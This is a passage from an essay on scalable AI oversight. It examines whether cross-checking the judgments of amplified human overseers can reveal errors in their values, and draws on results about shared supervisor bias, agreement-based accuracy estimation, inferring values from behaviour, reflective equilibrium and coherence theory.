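Buhl and colleagues don't think current techniques can support a strong case even in this limited setting, where a few mistakes could not cause a disaster. H's decision about whether to release a new model is outside that setting, because a single wrong verdict could do great harm. Buhl and colleagues also exclude questions that involve value judgments, because trial debates on those questions have no known right answers.

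## Whether cross-checking can find errors in an overseer's values

Developers can check judgments about values against each other even when they don't know the right answers. Several overseers can judge the same case, one overseer can judge several wordings of it, and assistants can search an overseer's past verdicts for contradictions. Amplification makes all these checks easier to run, but they can find an error only where two judgments differ.

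### Errors that all the judges share

Suppose three reviewers score how heavily a rare kind of accident should count against releasing a model, on a scale from 0 to 100. They answer 30, 35 and 40. Their errors are −5, 0 and 5 if the right score is 35, and −45, −40 and −35 if it is 75. The reviewers disagree by the same amounts in both cases, so their disagreement does not show what the right score is.

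More reviewers would not help. If f is the right answer to a question and e is a judge's error, the judge reports f + e. For any number h,

(f + h) + (e − h) = f + e

Li and Cai show that disagreement among supervisors reveals how far each one's error lies from the group's average error, but not the average itself. They show this by raising the right answer by h and lowering every supervisor's error by h, which leaves every report unchanged. Since h can differ from one question to the next, it can stand for any bias that all the supervisors share.

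They also constructed two imaginary worlds with the same two supervisors. Each supervisor answers every question the same way in both worlds, and only the right answers differ. In the first world, one supervisor has an average squared error of 3.25, and a student trained on that supervisor's labels does worse, at 4.25. In the second, the same supervisor's error is 11.25 and the student's is 8.25, because the student cannot reproduce all of the supervisor's mistakes. A developer should therefore rely on the supervisor in the first world and train the student in the second. But the labels are identical in both, so any procedure that uses only the labels will make the wrong choice at least half the time in one of the worlds.

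Here, a single correct answer would show which world is the actual one, because the right answers in one are the opposite of those in the other. A few correct labels are also enough when the answers aren't exact opposites, but if the labeled questions are chosen at random, they may not include rare kinds. If one question in a thousand concerns a particular harm, 500 randomly chosen questions have a 61 percent chance of including none about it.

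Hossain and colleagues also recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find mistakes that AI judges share. In up to 28 percent of their comparisons between AI systems, one system looked significantly better until they accounted for these shared mistakes.

The trusted examples must themselves be reliable. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compared three AI judges with human votes on 2,351 pairs of responses. All three judges disagreed with the human on the same 15.8 percent of pairs. Independent disagreements would have coincided on only 3.5 percent. The judges may share a bias, or the one user who voted on each pair may have had unusual tastes. The paper leaves both possibilities open but gives some evidence for the second. When the researchers combined the votes on each pair of AI systems, the judges shared only one wrong conclusion among 23 pairs. As in Kohli's test,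 though, a bias shared by most users would remain in the combined human votes.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Some methods estimate each judge's accuracy without an answer key. A well-known one, published by A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene in 1979, infers judges' reliability from how often they agree. As Li and Cai note, it assumes conditional independence, which means that, given the right answer to a question, a judge is no more or less likely to make a mistake when another judge has made it.

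A simplified version shows what depends on that assumption. If two judges each answer yes-or-no questions correctly with probability a, and err independently, they agree with probability

a² + (1 − a)²

Suppose the judges on a panel are equally accurate and make independent errors on yes-or-no questions. If every pair agrees on 68 percent of the questions, each judge's accuracy is either 80 percent or 20 percent. Anyone who assumes that the judges do better than chance will conclude that it is 80 percent.

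But suppose the judges share a moral outlook that gives the wrong answer to 30 percent of the questions. Each judge gives the outlook's answer 80 percent of the time, and their slips are independent. Every pair still agrees on 68 percent of questions, so the estimate is still 80 percent. That is how often each judge follows the outlook, but the judges are right only 62 percent of the time.

A similar problem arises with numerical scores. Li and Cai consider supervisors who each report some multiple of the right score plus an error. With at least three supervisors and a suitable independence condition, a developer can work out how to weight them, except for a scale factor common to them all. That factor can't be determined from unlabelled data, however much there is. A panel that gives every harm a tenth of its proper weight could therefore produce the same scores as a panel that correctly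 scores harms a tenth as large.

### Inferring values from behaviour

Developers could not identify H's values just by watching what H does instead of asking, because any set of values can be made to fit any behaviour, as Armstrong and Mindermann proved. Their proof assumes that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so watching for longer would not help. A helper that acted on its best guess about H's values could still fall short of the best result by half the largest amount possible.

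A preference for simple explanations makes things worse in one respect, because some very simple explanations are useless. Suppose a reviewer always approves models with rare harms. The reviewer might want nothing and act from fixed habit, might want to make exactly these decisions and make them perfectly, or might want the opposite of every decision and always pick the worst option. Each explanation predicts every verdict and requires little more than a list of the verdicts themselves.

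A sensible explanation has to contain much more. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of those people's values would have to specify how strong this bias is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that such an account is far from the simplest available. They do not prove this, and an explanation's simplicity depends partly on the programming language used to write it.

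People nevertheless often agree about when someone is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some normative assumptions, meaning assumptions they did not learn from observation. One might be that a choice someone regrets after calming down was probably a mistake. If a developer built such assumptions into an AI system, it could separate values from biases. But cross-checking with other people won't expose a wrong assumption if they share it.

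Asking H which choices were irrational is less reliable than it sounds. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that these judgments vary between cultures and individuals, and that people assess even their own values differently when the order of the questions changes.

### Four kinds of value-level error

Some values rest on a false factual belief. Suppose H gives little weight to harm among the new model's heaviest users because H believes they all read a warning and accepted the risk. An assistant checks the logs and finds that the app never displayed the warning. H still thinks consent matters, but now gives these users' harm more weight. Overseers with different beliefs might expose the mistake by disagreeing, but checking the logs would expose it even if every overseer shared H's belief. The assistant has to ask what H's weighting depends on, since H may never have stated the belief.

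Other verdicts change with wording or order. H might approve a filter that "blocks 99 percent of dangerous answers" and reject one that "lets through one dangerous answer in a hundred". More thought may not remove the effect. Knight, in *Reflective Equilibrium*, a survey of the philosophical debate, reports a study by Schwitzgebel and Cushman in which order and framing affected the moral judgments of professional philosophers. Neither reflection nor expertise in the topic reduced the effect. But it is easy to detect by comparing copies of H. If 80 percent approve under one wording and 40 percent under the other, the wording is influencing the verdict. The comparison doesn't show which wording brings H closer to the right verdict, and the right rate of approval could be higher or lower than both figures.

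A person's principles can also conflict with one another or with that person's verdicts. Suppose H believes that harm counts equally wherever people live, but has approved a model whose filters fail mainly in languages spoken abroad and rejected one whose filters failed equally often in English. The conflict may go unnoticed because the two decisions were months apart. A set of 200 past verdicts contains 19,900 pairs, too many for H to compare but not for a team of assistants. Amplification probably helps H's values most by finding such conflicts.

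After finding the conflict, H still has to decide which side of it to give up. H could refuse the next model with weak foreign-language filters, or could decide, on seeing the two verdicts together, that harm to people abroad never really mattered to H, and drop the principle.

An H who drops the principle may end up with a coherent but mistaken outlook. This H knows who will be harmed and how badly, gives the same verdict however the question is worded, and no longer holds any principle that the verdicts contradict. All of H's copies agree, leaving no inconsistency for cross-checking to find. Cross-checking also helped produce this outlook by prompting H to drop the one belief that conflicted with it.

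Real people's outlooks are rarely so consistent. Someone who ignores harm to foreigners may also believe false things about them or make exceptions for friends abroad, and an assistant could start by pointing these out. If H corrects all such problems and still ignores harm to foreigners, checking H's judgments against each other cannot find the error.

### Reflective equilibrium and its critics

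Philosophers have argued for decades over whether making one's moral views coherent gives any reason to think they are right. John Rawls proposed the method of reflective equilibrium in 1971. People start with what he called considered judgments, which they make when they are well informed and calm and have nothing to gain from the answer. They then look for general principles that fit those judgments, and revise both until they agree.

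Knight distinguishes a narrow version of the method, in which people mostly tidy up the views they began with, from the wide version that Rawls endorsed. Wide reflection considers every plausible principle, the arguments for and against each, and relevant theories from psychology, economics and other fields. It can overturn any starting view, but Rawls doubted that anyone could complete it. An amplified H could get further than any single philosopher, because thousands of copies could each study a different principle or objection.

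Norman Daniels, who developed Rawls's method, added a rule that the background theories supporting a moral principle should not rest on the same judgments as the principle itself. Suppose H feels that rare accidents matter little, and adopts the principle that developers answer only for harms they could foresee. H then defends the principle with a theory of responsibility, but believes the theory mainly because rare accidents seem to matter little, so the theory adds nothing to the original feeling. H is counting evidence from one source several times, as H did with the ten experiments.

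Critics object that bad starting views can survive the process. Richard Brandt argued in 1979 that nobody had given a reason to think a person's most strongly held moral beliefs are also the most credible. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath gave the extreme example of a person whose considered judgment is that morality requires killing people at random. The standard method would accept this judgment as a starting point because it sets conditions on how people form judgments but not on their content. If the person held the judgment firmly enough, they might have to adjust their other views to fit it.

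Peter Singer objected to relying on considered judgments even when nearly everyone shares them. Many people would divert a runaway trolley onto a track where it kills one person instead of five, but would not push someone off a footbridge to stop it. Singer thinks this difference has no moral significance and comes from an emotional response that evolved when people could kill only at close range. If he is right, the members of almost any panel of overseers would share the error and confirm one another's reaction.

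Defenders reply that the wide method already accommodates these objections. People who find Singer's argument convincing can revise or discard their reaction to the footbridge case, and people who learn about framing effects can correct for them. Most defenders also refuse to screen out unreasonable judgments in advance, because identifying them is part of the purpose of reflection. Singer found this reply too convenient and called the method "close to vacuous" because it seems able to accommodate any criticism.

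T. M. Scanlon, who defends the method, holds that someone can search for equilibrium conscientiously and still not be justified in accepting the resulting principles. Knight compares such a person to a scientist so committed to denying climate change that following correct procedure cannot help. Neither side thinks that coherence alone shows that the starting views were sound, so a developer could not cite H's coherence as proof of good values under either account.

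They disagree about whether anything better is available. Knight argues in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* that nobody can derive moral principles from morally neutral facts, which leaves little choice but to appeal to human judgment of some kind.

### When coherence is evidence of truth

Outside ethics, philosophers have worked out mathematically when coherence makes claims more credible. In *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, Olsson (2002) imagines three dubious witnesses to a robbery. One says John was at the scene, another that he has a gun, and a third that he put a large sum in the bank soon afterwards. The reports fit together so well that most people would suspect John, though they might not have believed any one witness alone. But a good novel is also coherent, perhaps more coherent than real life, and nobody takes its coherence as evidence that its events happened.

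Olsson argues that the witnesses differ from the novel because their reports are at least partly independent and each report makes its content somewhat more likely to be true. Suppose each witness is 1.5 times as likely to make a claim if it is true as if it is false, and the claim starts at even odds. One witness raises its probability to 60 percent, and five independent witnesses raise it to 88 percent. If the five agreed on their story beforehand, the probability stays at 60 percent. If each would have made the claim whether or not it was true, the probability stays at 50 percent, however many witnesses there are.

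When copies of H agree about a moral question, their agreement isn't independent evidence that they are right, because they share the same values. One person's verdicts on different cases may not be independent of each other either. If H's verdicts on thirty accidents all come from a single feeling that rare harms don't matter, their consistency shows only that H has that feeling every time.

Even with independent and partly reliable sources, more coherence does not always mean more credibility. Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, compare two sets of three claims, each with a 5 percent chance of being entirely true before anyone hears the sources. Once independent sources have reported all three claims, the probability that all are true is

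a₀ / (a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³)

Here a₀ is the prior chance that none of the claims is false, a₁ the chance that exactly one is false, and so on. A source's unreliability, x, is its chance of reporting a claim that is false divided by its chance of reporting one that is true.

| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that none is false | 5% | 5% |
| Chance that exactly one is false | 30% | 20% |
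| Chance that exactly two are false | 10% | 70% |
| Chance that all three are false | 55% | 5% |
| Probability all are true, reliable sources (x = 0.1) | 61% | 65% |
| Probability all are true, less reliable sources (x = 0.5) | 17% | 15% |

Set B is more credible when the sources are reliable, and Set A is more credible when they are less reliable. So whichever set someone calls more coherent, the other will be more credible at one of these levels of reliability. Bovens and Hartmann proved that no way of ranking sets by coherence avoids this if the ranking depends only on the probabilities of the claims. They suspect that some sets can't be ranked against each other.

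A developer might ask an assistant to find the most coherent set of principles that fits most of H's judgments, and train the next model on that set. Even if H's judgments were good evidence, the set's coherence would be no general reason to expect it to be the most credible. To compare the credibility of two sets, the developer would need to know how reliable H's moral judgments are, which the check was supposed to determine.

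### Whether reflection can be wrong

All these results assume that a claim can be true or false regardless of what the witnesses say. This is clearly the case for claims about a robbery, but philosophers disagree about whether it is the case for claims about values. Some philosophers who use reflective equilibrium, such as David Brink, are moral realists. They think there are objective moral facts and that reflection can give evidence about them. If they are right, Olsson's conditions apply in full, and an outlook might survive unlimited reflection and still be wrong, just as a theory might fit every observation astronomers have made and still be false.

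Under Irving and Askell's definition, however, H's values are whatever H would endorse after ideal reflection, so an outlook that survives that reflection cannot be an error. Suppose H would still disregard harm to foreigners after hearing every argument and learning every relevant fact. H would then be right about H's own values, and an AI system that adopted them would have learned correctly. Other people would have good reasons not to let H oversee anything, but comparing H's judgments with one another would not reveal those reasons.

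A coherent outlook can still be mistaken under this definition, because nobody's actual reflection is ideal. Knight describes a radical version of reflective equilibrium, due to Michael DePaul, in which a person may go through something like a religious conversion after reading Marx or Nietzsche. Similarly, H might have a coherent outlook but abandon it after reading one more book. Comparing H's existing judgments would not reveal this, but assistants could look for arguments H hasn't seen and show H the best of them.

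That gives the assistants a good deal of power. Rawls accepted that one person might have more than one equilibrium, and that which one they reach might depend on the course of their reflection. If so, whoever chooses the order of the arguments may be choosing H's values, which is close to what Armstrong feared from the king's ministers. Developers could test for this by giving several copies of H the same arguments in different orders. If the copies ended up with different values, it would be hard to call any one copy's values a correction of the others'. If they all ended up with the same values, the order probably did not matter, though the selection of arguments still might.

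### Where outside evidence could come from

Li and Cai's result suggests that a few trusted answers might help a lot. In ethics, the closest thing to a trusted answer may be what Rawls called a "provisional fixed point", a conviction so firm that people expect any acceptable theory to agree with it. His examples were that racial discrimination and religious intolerance are unjust. A developer could reject any overseer or trained model whose judgments contradicted these convictions. But a fixed point can reveal only errors that lead to answers contradicting it. For example, an overseer could always oppose racial discrimination and still give rare accidents a tenth of the weight they deserve.

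Disagreement between people with different starting values is another kind of evidence. If H scores an accident at 40 and someone from a very different background scores it at 80, at least one of them is wrong by 20 points or more, provided the question has one right answer. Scanlon advises finding where their reasoning diverged. They may have started with different judgments, revised them differently, or considered different principles, and at each step they can ask who had the better reason. Assistants could keep the records this would require.

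Agreement between such people is more informative than agreement between copies. In his later work, Rawls hoped that utilitarians, Kantians and religious believers could converge on the same political principles, each for their own reasons. That convergence is evidence of moral truth only if each group's judgments are at least slightly reliable and the groups' mistakes have different causes. An evolved reaction like the one Singer describes would be a cause of error shared by every group. Under Irving and Askell's definition, other people's considered views are evidence about what H would endorse only to the extent that H would respond to the same reasons.

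Developers could also test a system on moral judgments that people later reversed. They might give it the facts and arguments available to people who defended slavery, and see whether it rejects slavery. They would have to train the model only on older texts, because a language model trained on later ones would have read how the debate ended. The test also assumes that the later view is better. That is easy to accept for slavery, but societies also change their minds because of fashion, war or money, and the people who pick the test cases will pick reversals they approve of. A system that shared their views would pass. The test would also miss any error that nearly everyone still makes, because people have not yet reversed that judgment.

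Developers can avoid part of this problem by testing the system against H's own changes of mind. If H judged fifty cases five years ago and now regrets six of the verdicts, they can check whether the amplified system, working from H's old views, would have predicted those six. They still have to assume that H's views changed because H became wiser, and not just because of age or fatigue, but they don't have to assume that the rest of society is right.

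Another possible check is whether an argument persuades people in many different groups. An argument for counting harm to foreigners equally seems less likely to depend on one group's prejudices if it changes minds among nationalists, libertarians and socialists. This assumes that the groups don't share weaknesses, but the petition about the dying girl would probably move people in all three.

Researchers could partly allow for that by testing arguments on both sides. Suppose the best argument for equal weight persuades 30 percent of the people who rejected equal weight, and the best argument against it persuades only 5 percent of the people who accepted it. If the two audiences were equally open-minded to begin with, a general readiness to be persuaded would not explain the difference. But the difference could still come from a reaction that everyone shares, or from a writer, human or AI,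 who argues better for the side they already favour.
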